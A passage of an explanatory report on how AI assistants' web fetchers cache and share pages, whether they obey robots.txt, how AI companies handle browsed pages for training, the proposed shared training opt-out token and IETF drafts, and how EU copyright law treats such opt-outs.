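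HTTP's "private" caching setting lets a browser keep a copy of a page for its own user but forbids a cache that serves many people from doing so. This makes it awkward to call an AI assistant a kind of browser. A company that skips robots.txt because its fetcher stands in for the reader's browser, then gives the reader's copy to other customers, is claiming the freedoms of both a browser and a shared cache. Shared caches are long established and widely accepted, and a content delivery network (CDN) is one example, but a CDN works for the site and follows its instructions about how long to keep pages.

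Reusing fetched pages also makes answers out of date. The researchers changed pages on their test sites and kept asking about them. They also asked each service for numbers that only increase, such as the height of a blockchain, as shown on public websites, and worked out how old the answers were.

| Service | A changed test page begins to reach answers | Typical age of answers about public counters |
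|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After about 30 minutes | About an hour |
| xAI | After a day or more | About eight hours |
| Anthropic | After a day or more | About eleven hours |
| Google | Not tested | Almost current |

An assistant could still repeat a false statement about somebody the day after a newspaper corrects it, even if the newspaper's log shows a fetch of the corrected page. After OpenAI's fetcher had downloaded the new version of a page, about 60 percent of the answers to follow-up questions still quoted the old one. The researchers guess that OpenAI's tool answers from the copy it already holds, while the fetch refreshes that copy for the next question. If they are right, many of the visits OpenAI makes for one user mainly benefit whoever asks next.

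AI services can also keep reporting an error after the page has been fixed. The researchers let a page return an error, repaired it and asked the services about it again. Anthropic kept reporting the page as broken for the whole test, up to about 11 hours. OpenAI sent no new request for about the first 25 minutes, and it still quoted the error in 70 percent of the later trials.

Chen and colleagues tried five kinds of personalised link to see whether a page personalised for one user could reach another through a shared copy. They found no leak, but they did not test pages that depend on cookies, as most pages behind a login do.

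Nobody outside the companies knows how much sharing fetched copies between users reduces the load on a site, because the researchers could measure how long a copy lasts but not how often a company uses it. The saving is probably largest on popular pages, which a CDN can already serve from its own copies. Obscure pages take the origin server more work, but their copies will often expire before anyone else asks for them. Sharing also means that the site's log no longer shows how many people a page reached, because it counts fetches rather than answers, and that a publisher that charges for each fetch is paid once however many people the copy serves.

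### Whether a user's visit can end in training

A copy kept for half an hour or a day to serve other customers is temporary, but text added to a training set stays there permanently. Server logs don't record whether companies train on the pages that users open, and Chen and colleagues did not test for it, so the evidence comes from the companies' own policies.

OpenAI trains on conversations from personal accounts unless the user turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. It does not train on temporary chats or, by default, on conversations from business accounts. If a user who has opted out presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, OpenAI may still train on that entire conversation. The University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) describes a general move among technology tools from asking permission to training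 by default.

The same setting also applies to the web pages that an agent opens. ChatGPT can carry out tasks in a browser on OpenAI's remote computer, and OpenAI says in *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* that it handles information from the websites involved according to the user's data controls. If a user has never opened those settings, OpenAI can apparently use the pages ChatGPT visits for them as training material.

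OpenAI was more careful with Atlas, the browser it offered until 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, training on the pages people browsed was off by default and had its own switch. Pages that a user attached to a chat in the sidebar fell under the ordinary chat setting, which is on by default. In its *Publishers and Developers FAQ*, OpenAI also promised site operators that if they barred GPTBot, its training crawler, it would respect that for content it acquired through people's use of Atlas. OpenAI has since retired the browser. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the last day and pointed users to OpenAI's desktop app and Chrome extension. It is unclear whether the promise, which named Atlas, carries over to those products.

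How Google handles these pages depends on the browser. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and accompanying guidance, Gemini in Chrome sends Google the content and URL of the current tab and any other tabs the user has shared. If the user's "Keep activity" setting is on, Google saves "info from websites that you visit" and uses saved activity to train its models. It logs page content only temporarily and leaves it out of the saved activity, so the full text of a page may never reach the training data.

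Gemini can also use a remote browser for longer tasks, including on sites where the user has an account, but only when "Keep activity" is on. Google says the data it collects from the remote browser includes "screen captures or other page content," and that it uses this data to improve its AI models, among other purposes. For work accounts, Google promises not to train generative models on web pages without permission.

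Anthropic uses consumers' chats to improve its models if they allow it. Even without permission, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules. When a user has agreed, the training material includes the whole conversation and the data collected while using Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Incognito chats and raw content from connected services such as Google Drive are exempt. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains in these policies how it treats a page that a chatbot fetched to answer an ordinary question. If the page's text counts as part of the conversation, the same settings apply to it.

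Under these current policies, the user decides whether to allow training. A site operator who has told a company's training crawler to stay away has no say in what a subscriber shows to the company's assistant. Few people would call it scraping when a user pastes an article into a chat, but an agent passes on each page as it works, without the user deciding each time to share it. Agents probably collect much less text this way than a crawler does, but it may include pages that no crawler would reach. Anthropic's *Model training notice* states that the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, does not open password-protected pages and respects signals not to crawl. Claude for Chrome works in the user's own browser, where the user may be logged in to a newspaper, a forum or a shop. A subscriber who has allowed training and asks the extension to summarise an article could give Anthropic text that ClaudeBot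 would not have collected.

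## How robots.txt works and which AI systems follow it

Site operators can tell ClaudeBot and other crawlers to stay away by publishing robots.txt, a plain text file that anyone can open by adding "/robots.txt" to a site's address. The rules work only if the company running the crawler chooses to follow them, and not all large AI companies do when fetching a page for a user.

### From custom to standard

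Martijn Koster came up with robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his website, according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Servers were expensive then and often broke under heavy load, Kozak recalls in Techdirt, but operators also wanted search engines to find their pages. The file let them keep crawlers out of some parts of a site while leaving the rest open. Search engines adopted it, and it remained an informal custom until 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as a proposed standard, RFC 9309. Koster wrote the standard with three Google employees.

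Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in *RFC 9309* that robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization" and that crawlers "are requested to honor" them. They warn that listing private folders in the file shows everyone where those folders are, and they advise anyone who needs real protection to use a security measure such as a login.

The robots.txt standard is vague about which programs its rules address. It describes crawlers as "automated clients", and its only example is a search engine's crawler, which follows links from page to page. Its example of an ordinary client is a browser, which displays a page. ChatGPT's fetcher fits neither description well. It is automated, but it doesn't go through a site page by page, and it passes the page to a model instead of displaying it. Kozak notes that the standard doesn't define "crawler" as a contract or statute would, and that most of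 its hints about the term concern bulk access, such as the worry that crawlers may visit "the entirety" of a site. A literal reading of "automated clients" therefore favours applying the rules to fetchers, although the reason for the rules favours exempting them.

### How a crawler applies the rules

A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group begins with one or more User-agent lines, which name the visitors it covers, and continues with Allow and Disallow lines, which give the beginnings of addresses those visitors may or may not open. A crawler that follows the standard takes three steps to work out whether it may open a page.

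1. It looks for a group that contains its own name, ignoring capital letters. If several groups contain the name, it combines them.
2. If no group contains its name, it uses the wildcard group, marked with an asterisk. If the file has no wildcard group either, the crawler may open everything.
3. It compares the page's address with each rule in its group, and the longest rule that matches decides. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule tie, Allow wins. If no rule matches, the crawler may open the page.

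Suppose a recipe site publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/soups/
```

The operator has disallowed OpenAI's training crawler, allowed its search crawler on most of the site and not mentioned its fetcher, ChatGPT-User. Under the standard, each may open the following pages.

| Page | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
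|---|---|---|---|
| /bread | No | Yes | Yes |
| /archive/pies/apple | No | No | Yes |
| /archive/soups/leek | No | Yes | Yes |
| /drafts/cake | No | Yes | No |

The only rule for GPTBot disallows every path that begins with a slash. All paths on the site do, so GPTBot may not open anything except robots.txt, which is always allowed.

Two rules match the leek soup page for OAI-SearchBot. The Allow rule takes precedence because it is longer (15 characters versus 9), so the crawler may open the page. It may also open the drafts, which the operator probably didn't intend. A crawler with its own group ignores the wildcard group, so the operator would have to repeat the rule about drafts in OAI-SearchBot's group.

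ChatGPT-User has no group of its own, so the wildcard rules would keep it out of the drafts, but only if OpenAI applies robots.txt to this fetcher.

Programmers also get these rules wrong. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the software used in an earlier study misread about 10 percent of robots.txt files.

The standard also covers crawlers that can't read the file. If the server returns an error code from 500 to 599, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. If the server returns a code from 400 to 499, which includes both "not found" and "forbidden", the crawler may open anything on the site. Operators may not realize that if their firewall refuses a crawler every page, including robots.txt, the standard allows the crawler to act as if the site had no rules. Anthropic similarly warns that blocking its IP addresses may not reliably opt a site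 out, because its bots can then no longer read the file.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tell operators that they can control the companies' ordinary crawlers through robots.txt. They differ on user-triggered fetches.

OpenAI's documentation used to present robots.txt as the way to control both its crawlers, GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, and its fetcher, ChatGPT-User. PPC Land reported that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed ChatGPT-User from that statement and added the current wording, that the rules "may not apply" to visits a user starts. The change probably explains why ChatGPT's fetcher obeyed robots.txt in Cloudflare's test but never requested it in Chen and colleagues' tests a year later. The new wording is weaker than PPC Land's reading of it, that the fetcher will ignore the file, and site operators can't tell from it when the rules do apply.

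Perplexity gives the same reason. Its spokesperson told Wired in 2024, as quoted by Techdirt, that when a user gives the assistant an address, it works as if the user had opened the page, copied the text and pasted it into Perplexity. Perplexity now says that Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

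Google's fetchers, including Google-Agent, generally ignore robots.txt for the same reason. TollBit (2026), which sells bot controls to publishers, points out that Google-Agent is unusually easy to recognise because it has a clear name and a published list of IP addresses. An operator can therefore block it at the server, but not through robots.txt.

Anthropic acknowledges that users start Claude-User's visits, but it still lets site operators decide whether to allow them. It warns that blocking Claude-User may make a site less visible in users' searches. Anthropic says its data collection should be transparent, its crawling should not be disruptive, and its bots respect requests not to crawl. The promise to respect these requests covers Claude-User, ClaudeBot and Claude-SearchBot. Anthropic describes Claude-Agent on a separate page.

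Other companies' practices are less clear. Meta's documentation names Meta-ExternalFetcher as its assistant's fetcher, but Liu and colleagues never saw that name in their logs. Meta instead used two other names, each for both training crawls and user requests, so an operator could not refuse one use and allow the other. ByteDance has not promised that Bytespider will follow robots.txt. xAI's fetcher declares no name of its own, so an operator cannot write a rule specifically for it.

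### Measured obedience

Two papers at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference tested whether AI companies' programs follow robots.txt, both using data gathered before OpenAI changed its wording.

Liu and colleagues built two small websites. One site's robots.txt file disallowed all automated visitors with a wildcard group, and the other's disallowed AI companies' programs by name. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine AI programs visited unprompted. Seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, OAI-SearchBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file. The visit puzzled the researchers because they hadn't asked ChatGPT to make it.

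In November 2024 the team tested fetchers by asking assistants to open pages on the two sites. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant both read the file and stopped. The team then tried the 5,000 most popular apps in ChatGPT's store and found 23 fetchers run by outside developers. Only one read the file and obeyed it. Another failed to read it because of a bug, one usually skipped it, and the other 20 never requested it.

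The researchers conclude that most AI assistants' fetchers do not follow robots.txt. That is true if each fetcher counts once, but ChatGPT's own fetcher, which followed it, probably opened far more pages than the 23 outside fetchers combined. The better conclusion for late 2024 is that large companies' fetchers followed robots.txt and small developers' mostly didn't.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on a busy website at the researchers' university. They used four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The ordinary version allowed almost everything. Of the others, one asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, another limited them to one folder, and the third barred them from the whole site. The team exempted eight bots, mostly search engines' crawlers, from the folder limit and the full ban.

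The researchers calculated the share of each program's requests that complied. For the waiting rule, they used the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. When robots.txt barred a program from the whole site, the program could properly request only that file, so a score of 100 percent means it requested the file and nothing else.

| Program | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to one folder | Stayed out of the site |
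|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, fetcher) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, search) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| SkypeUriPreview (Microsoft, link previews) | 73% | 1% | 0% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs fully obeyed the rule barring them from the whole site. ChatGPT-User apparently came about 1,100 times in those two weeks and requested only robots.txt each time. GPTBot and ChatGPT-User complied poorly with the rule limiting them to one folder, even though it was less strict. A fault in how OpenAI's programs read a group containing both Allow and Disallow lines seems more likely than deliberate disobedience. PerplexityBot mostly kept to the permitted folder but largely ignored the full ban.

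The scores for waiting are weak evidence that a program followed the rule, because a program that came only once counted as having waited and many programs left long gaps between requests anyway. ChatGPT-User scored slightly worse after the researchers introduced the rule. ClaudeBot's score didn't change significantly, though Anthropic says its bots respect such delays "where appropriate". The delay rule is not part of RFC 9309, but many crawlers recognise it.

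Kim and colleagues' main finding is that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. Across all kinds of bot, average compliance was 62 percent for the 30-second delay, 31 percent for the folder limit and 26 percent for the full refusal. Part of that drop comes from how compliance was measured, since a slow bot can obey the delay by accident, but a bot that visits the site can't obey a full refusal by accident.

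Fifteen of 47 bots didn't request robots.txt under either the folder limit or the full refusal. Under the standard, crawlers should not rely on a stored copy for more than 24 hours, but on three other sites, fewer than 40 percent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked the file at least once a week. A program also failed this test if it had no reason to visit for a week, which could easily happen to a fetcher on a quiet site.

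Impostors probably explain little of the disobedience. Based on visits from unusual networks, the researchers found 18 well-known bot names that impostors might have used, but most of those names had fewer than five suspicious requests, and the university had already filtered out many impostors. The study has a bigger gap: it covers only programs that give their own names, so its results leave out scrapers posing as Chrome.

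Neither paper gives a result for Claude-User. In an informal test, Willison (2025) found that it "appears to obey robots.txt", and Chen and colleagues later saw Anthropic's fetcher request the file before almost every page. Both results fit Anthropic's promise, but published logs from a test on a site that refuses Claude-User would be better evidence.

The best figures for 2026 come from TollBit's report on the first half of the year, which Search Engine Journal summarises. On the European sites in the report, about 15 percent of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified reached addresses the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each opened disallowed pages on nearly half of the sites that had listed them by name. TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt fails, and it counts every such request as a bypass, even if the fetcher's operator never promised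 to follow the file. But the figure for ChatGPT-User is consistent with OpenAI's documentation. It may also understate how often the fetcher disregards the file, because a site that no ChatGPT user asked about would record no bypass.

### Why refusing a fetcher can fail

A site operator who blocks GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, in robots.txt can expect it to stop, but blocking ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for users, may have no effect. The immediate reason is company policy, though AI companies also lose more when a fetcher obeys a block. Leaving one site out of a training crawl hardly matters, whereas a blocked fetcher can't deliver a page the customer may have asked for.

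Companies that train models also face some legal pressure to follow robots.txt. Liu and colleagues note that a draft code of practice under the European Union's AI Act required signatories to respect the file if they wanted to rely on copyright exceptions for text and data mining. A company can argue that such a rule doesn't cover answering one person's question from one page, which is a different activity.

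Site operators also need to know which bots to name in the file. A handful of large companies run the best-known training crawlers and publish their names. Fetchers are spread across many more developers, as the 23 fetchers behind ChatGPT's apps show, and no operator can keep track of every small developer. A wildcard group would cover them all in principle, but it would also refuse every search engine the operator hadn't listed separately.

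Disallowing a fetcher in robots.txt may not keep a page out of an assistant's answers, even if the fetcher obeys. OpenAI says that ChatGPT-User doesn't determine whether a site appears in ChatGPT's search results, and that operators should use OAI-SearchBot to control that. If an operator disallows ChatGPT-User but allows OAI-SearchBot, the site's text may still appear in answers built from the search index. Disallowing both gives up the site's place in those results, and ChatGPT-User may still visit. Fox advises operators who want to stop user-triggered fetchers to block them at the server or the CDN.

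### Should the file cover fetchers?

The simplest argument for applying robots.txt to fetchers is that a program on an AI company's server is an automated client, whoever asked it to run. This is also clearly workable, since Anthropic's fetchers follow robots.txt and ChatGPT's and Meta's did in 2024. When robots.txt blocks a page, the assistant can still give the user the link to open in a browser.

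Fetchers can also cause the problem that led Koster to invent robots.txt, because individually trivial requests can add up to millions a day, as Cloudflare estimated for Perplexity-User. Kozak adds that robots.txt has outgrown its original purpose and now also settles conflicts over money, so it may make sense to extend the standard to agents that users direct.

In Field v. Google, a 2006 copyright case, the court found Google's stored copies of web pages lawful, partly because site operators could easily opt out through robots.txt. A commenter on Kozak's article, who said he had been Google's technical expert in the case, argued that the analysis changes if crawlers ignore the file. His argument applies most to services that reuse a page fetched for one user to answer others.

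The main argument against applying robots.txt to every automated client is that a person opening a page never had to consult the file, so software acting for that person shouldn't have to either. The rules would also catch software that few people object to. The program behind Skype's link previews scored zero for compliance in Kim and colleagues' test when the file disallowed all access, but it only shows people what a link in their conversation leads to. If Google's Read Aloud had to obey the file, a site operator's rule against crawlers could stop someone from having an article read to them.

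Many existing rules also predate AI fetchers. An operator might use the wildcard group to keep crawlers out of a site's search pages, where they could request endless combinations of results, but not object to an assistant opening one of those pages for a reader. Fewer than 2 percent of the popular sites that Liu and colleagues examined block all crawlers from the entire site, so most wildcard rules are partial, like this one.

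That objection is a reason to ignore the wildcard group, but not to ignore a rule that names the fetcher. An operator who writes "User-agent: ChatGPT-User" knows what the program is and doesn't want it. Companies could treat the two cases differently, and Google's AdsBot is a precedent, since it ignores the wildcard group with the permission of the sites concerned. The operators of the sites in TollBit's figures had named the fetchers, which opened the pages anyway. OpenAI's reason for this applies however clearly the file states the operator's wishes.

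## Opting out of AI training without refusing visits

A site operator may be happy for an assistant to open a recipe for someone who wants to cook it, but not want the recipe in a training set. Robots.txt has no rule for this preference, because its rules cover only which pages a visitor may request, not what happens to the copies.

Operators work around this by treating a visitor's name as a sign of its purpose, for example by disallowing GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports in its survey *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that about 38 percent of sites barred GPTBot from every page and 41 percent barred Common Crawl's CCBot.

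The workaround depends on each company using a separate bot for each purpose. It fails when a subscriber opens an article with Claude for Chrome, because the text then reaches Anthropic without a visit from ClaudeBot. It also fails with new crawlers, which get only a site's default rules until the operator hears of them. Martin Thomson, a Mozilla engineer who co-edits technical drafts on the subject, makes this point on his blog, Low Entropy. He adds that if sites could state which uses they accept, a company could fetch each page once and let each product use only the pages whose operators had agreed to that use.

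Google-Extended is already a rule about use, but it covers only one company. Such rules are also harder to check than access rules. A crawler that ignores an access rule leaves a trace in the site's log, but Thomson concedes that operators have no obvious way to tell whether a company has respected their wishes about a copy it already holds.

### The shared signal

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works on technical standards at Anthropic, submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) for a training opt-out that every company could read. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would honour it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Kelley's example file reads:

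```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a use, which Kelley calls a "policy token", where it would normally name a crawler. The ordinary matching rules apply, so the longer Allow rule takes precedence for the press kit. The operator has agreed to training on the press kit but asked companies not to train on the rest of the site.

The group does not affect which bots may open the pages. GPTBot and ChatGPT-User may both request every page on this site, because the file has no group for either and no wildcard group. "Disallow: /" would shut GPTBot out of the whole site if it stood under GPTBot's name, but under the new name it only opts the site out of training. As Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, an operator who also objects to the load has to disallow the crawlers separately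 or block them.

Kelley could have invented a new kind of line instead of a new name. Sasson explains that a new name is safer because Google's software for reading robots.txt discards lines it doesn't recognise.

A crawler that finds no group under its own name falls back on the wildcard group, but the training token never does, probably because operators wrote their wildcard groups to manage crawling. Suppose the recipe site's wildcard group, written in 2015, disallows only its search pages. The usual matching rules allow any page that no rule covers. If the token fell back on that group, the operator would have refused training on the search pages and agreed to training on all the recipes without intending either.

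For the same reason, Kelley treats a robots.txt file without the new group as expressing no preference, which he notes is true of every file already published. Strictly, this leaves the choice to the company and does not grant permission. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on standards, objects that under the draft, training is permitted unless a publisher opts out. Springer is probably right about the result, because companies already train on pages whose operators have said nothing.

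### What the four companies promised

The companies will all read the same line but won't all respond to it in the same way. The table is based on Rijo's and Sasson's accounts of the announcements.

| Company | What the opt-out covers | Answers built from retrieved pages | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Training future Gemini models | Also covered in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI | Early 2027 |
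| Microsoft | Training | Separate preference, set page by page | 1 February 2027 |
| OpenAI | Training | Existing robots.txt rules still apply | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | Training | Not covered by Kelley's draft | Work has begun, no date |

Google's version is the least suited to an operator who wants pages read but not trained on. If a site uses the shared line and has no rule for Google-Extended, Google will treat Google-Extended as disallowed. Google-Extended also controls grounding, which means supplying pages from the search index to a model as it writes an answer. Refusing training therefore also keeps the site out of grounded answers in Gemini's apps. An operator can restore grounding by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to keep grounding while refusing training.

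PPC Land reports that in June 2026 Google launched a separate switch for the AI answers in Google Search, after the UK competition regulator ordered it to offer one. Sites are included unless they use the switch to opt out.

Microsoft lets a website operator refuse training and still allow grounding, which is the default. A middle setting, DisallowExtended, lets Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, use a page for grounding but keeps it out of the grounding services that Microsoft sells to other businesses.

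Microsoft is also withdrawing an older control. In 2023, its *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content* let operators use two existing page tags, NoCache and NoArchive, to limit both Bing Chat answers and training. From 1 March 2027 the tags will no longer work for either purpose, and a page without a new preference will default to allowing grounding. Once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it disregards the old tags on every page, so an operator who converts ten pages as a trial loses their protection on all the others. Sites still using the tags on 15 December 2026 can set a temporary grounding preference in Bing's tools for site owners.

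OpenAI has not explained which rule applies if a site allows GPTBot but opts out through the shared line, or the reverse. Meta has made no commitment, though a spokesperson wrote that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to state preferences.

Text can also still reach training sets by routes the promises don't cover. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that manages advertising for publishers, called the token "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying text from other scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl's. The objection is serious because major AI companies already train on Common Crawl's archive. Microsoft says it will honour the preferences as it crawls, so it is unclear what happens to pages that arrive through a user's browser.

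Abu-Fadel also reports figures from ScalePost, which measures how AI services use publishers' sites. The four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and only 0.15 percent were for robots.txt. That low share does not by itself show that the crawlers ignored the file, because it amounts to up to 1,000 requests for robots.txt per property per day, and a crawler that follows the standard needs only one a day. However, the average could include a crawler that never requests the file.

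### The IETF's older proposal

The IETF had been working on the problem for almost two years when Kelley submitted his draft. Its AI Preferences working group began in January 2025 and was due to finish that August. The group's page, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, lists a new deadline of August 2026, which has also passed.

The group's own design uses a new line called Content-Usage. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, give this robots.txt file as an example:

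```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The operator lets every crawler open every page but asks them not to train on any. Unlike Kelley's token, the preference belongs to a group for particular crawlers. It can therefore go in the wildcard group, but a crawler with its own group ignores the wildcard group's preference. A server can also send the same preference in a header with the page, which would reach a fetcher that never opens robots.txt. In either form, a new preference applies only once a crawler has read it and fetched the page again.

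Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define what the words mean. Their September draft has three categories.

| Label | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| train-ai | Using a page to change a generative model's learned parameters | Training models used only for other tasks, such as classification |
| ai-use | Giving a page to a generative model as input | Pages the user provides directly |
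| search | Selecting pages and linking to them, with excerpts | Summaries |

With this vocabulary an operator could write "train-ai=n, ai-use=y", which means almost exactly "read this for a user but do not train on it". Kelley's token can express only the refusal of training. But Keller and Thomson's draft carries a notice that it does not reflect the group's consensus, and the companies have committed to Kelley's.

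The group has disagreed over nearly every part of the vocabulary. When it asked for final comments on an earlier version in September 2025, several participants objected to the whole approach. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports their argument that AI is a technique, not a purpose, so refusing AI is a little like refusing to let anyone process a page with Python. Search engines were the hard case because they use AI both to rank pages and to summarise them. Many publishers want to appear in search results and nowhere else, but search companies told the group that they could not guarantee a sensible ranking for pages they were not allowed to process. The current draft settles this by letting a search engine train models on a page if it uses those models only for search.

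The definition of training has moved back and forth too. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a strong preference in the room for a broad definition covering any AI model. Some participants feared that a narrow definition would let a company train a model for another purpose and later use it to generate text. Others worried that a broad one would cover spam filters and software that detects images of child abuse. By September the draft covered only generative models.

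The most relevant dispute is over retrieval. Publishers' representatives argued in April that AI answers were replacing search visits and sometimes garbled their sources, citing "Frankenstein recipes" as an example. Another participant replied that controlling how people use information after publication goes against the bargain of the open web. Someone also raised the problem that users can get around a site's rules for crawlers by pasting a web address into a chatbot.

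The draft's exception for pages "directly provided by the user" is meant to draw this line, but the group has not decided whether giving an address counts as providing the page. The exception clearly applies if a user uploads a saved article. It clearly doesn't apply if the user asks a question and the software picks five pages, so those fetches would fall under "ai-use" even though a person started them. A pasted link falls between these two cases, and it is the case in which a fetcher is most like a browser. The training category has no such exception, and the April minutes record agreement that a company that trains on retrieved pages must also respect the training preference. A company could thus use a page that a user hands over to answer that user, but not to train its model.

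A discussion on the IETF mailing list about what counts as "directly provided by the user" ran from 31 August into early September. In October, a participant asked why the group was protecting "non-consensual" use on behalf of users. The disagreement is close to the one between Cloudflare and Perplexity, but it concerns the use of content rather than access to it.

### What an opt-out weighs in European law

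In the European Union, a preference about use can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive creates an exception that lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The exception doesn't apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved this use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works published online. A company then needs a licence or some other legal ground for copying. If the rights holder reserves nothing, the exception applies, whereas Kelley's draft leaves open how to treat silence.

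The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. A 2025 IETF draft, reproduced by the European think tank Open Future (2026), defined its broadest category in almost the same words. According to the group's notes from a London meeting that July, some participants wanted to keep the European term so that the signal would clearly count as a reservation, while others objected to the name.

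The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Its signatories, which include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta, commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it, and to respecting other machine-readable signals that standards bodies have adopted or that are technically mature and widely used. The code is voluntary, though the Internet Society's *AI Preferences (aipref)* (2026) notes that the EU is pressing AI companies hard to adopt it.

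The shared training signal does not fit the code well. A crawler that strictly follows RFC 9309 looks for its own name or the wildcard and ignores a group called "__usage_ai-training". The signal would have to qualify as one of the code's other signals, and a five-week-old draft that no company yet honours is hardly in wide use. The signal looks stronger under Article 4 itself, because it names training and software can read it. A company that has announced it will read the line would have difficulty arguing in court that the reservation was unreadable.

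Article 4 gives the right to make the reservation to the rights holder, but the site's operator writes robots.txt. A newspaper usually controls the rights in its own articles, while a forum may not control the copyright in its members' posts. Keller and Thomson accept that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server.

German courts have considered what counts as machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that published a dataset of nearly six billion links to images with descriptions. While building the dataset in 2021, LAION downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency's website and used software to check that the picture matched its description. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, forbade automated programs.

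The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under a separate exception for scientific research, which rights holders cannot opt out of. In passing, it suggested that a reservation in ordinary language might well be machine-readable, since AI systems can now understand such sentences. The appeal court in Hamburg also ruled for LAION in December 2025. It found that the general mining exception covered the download as well, because Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could have read the agency's terms as a reservation.

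Under the appeal court's reasoning, whether an opt-out counts depends on the technology available when the copying took place. An opt-out written in a site's terms may therefore be more likely to hold against copying done in 2026, when language models can easily read terms of service, than against copying done in 2021. Operators would be unwise to rely on this. IPTC recommends thirteen techniques for stating an opt-out, which suggests that publishers don't know which one a court will accept. Both judgments also concerned the making of a dataset, and neither decided whether everything a company does to train a model counts as text and data mining.

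### Whether European opt-outs reach a user-triggered fetch

The code of practice mostly does not cover a fetcher that opens a page to answer one question, because its robots.txt commitment concerns crawlers that gather data for mining and for training the signatories' models. The commitment would matter if the company later trained on the page. Article 4 arguably goes further in that case, because a reservation applies to a use of the work, regardless of which program collected the copy. A publisher that has validly reserved its rights could invoke the reservation against training on an article that a subscriber opened with an AI browser extension, even though no crawler visited the page.

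It is less clear whether Article 4 covers the fetch itself. A model that summarises an article analyses text automatically and generates information, so the definition of mining can be read to include it. On that reading, a company could rely on the exception only if the publisher had not reserved its rights against summaries, and a publisher that refuses only AI training has not done so.

On the other reading, answering a question from one article is closer to reading than to mining. The company would then need a different exception, most likely the one for temporary copies in the EU's 2001 copyright directive. Such copies must be transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process, serve only to enable a lawful use or a transmission between others, and have no economic significance of their own. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice applied that exception to the copies a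 browser makes on screen and in its cache when someone reads a web page, in a case between a British public relations association and a newspaper licensing agency.

That ruling is the closest European law comes to supporting the claim that fetching is only browsing. It fits a fetcher that opens a page, passes it to the model and discards it. The fit is weaker for xAI's and OpenAI's fetchers, because both companies keep the page and use it to answer other customers, and a copy that saves a company from fetching the page again has some economic value of its own. The exception also does not cover an answer that repeats long passages of the article, because the user then receives a new copy of the text.

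## How site operators identify, admit and block automated visitors

A publisher can enforce an opt-out in court only after a company has copied the page. To prevent the copying, an operator has to recognise the program and refuse its request. Operators want very different things from automated visitors, and their tools are much better at recognising companies that identify themselves than programs that don't.

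### What operators want

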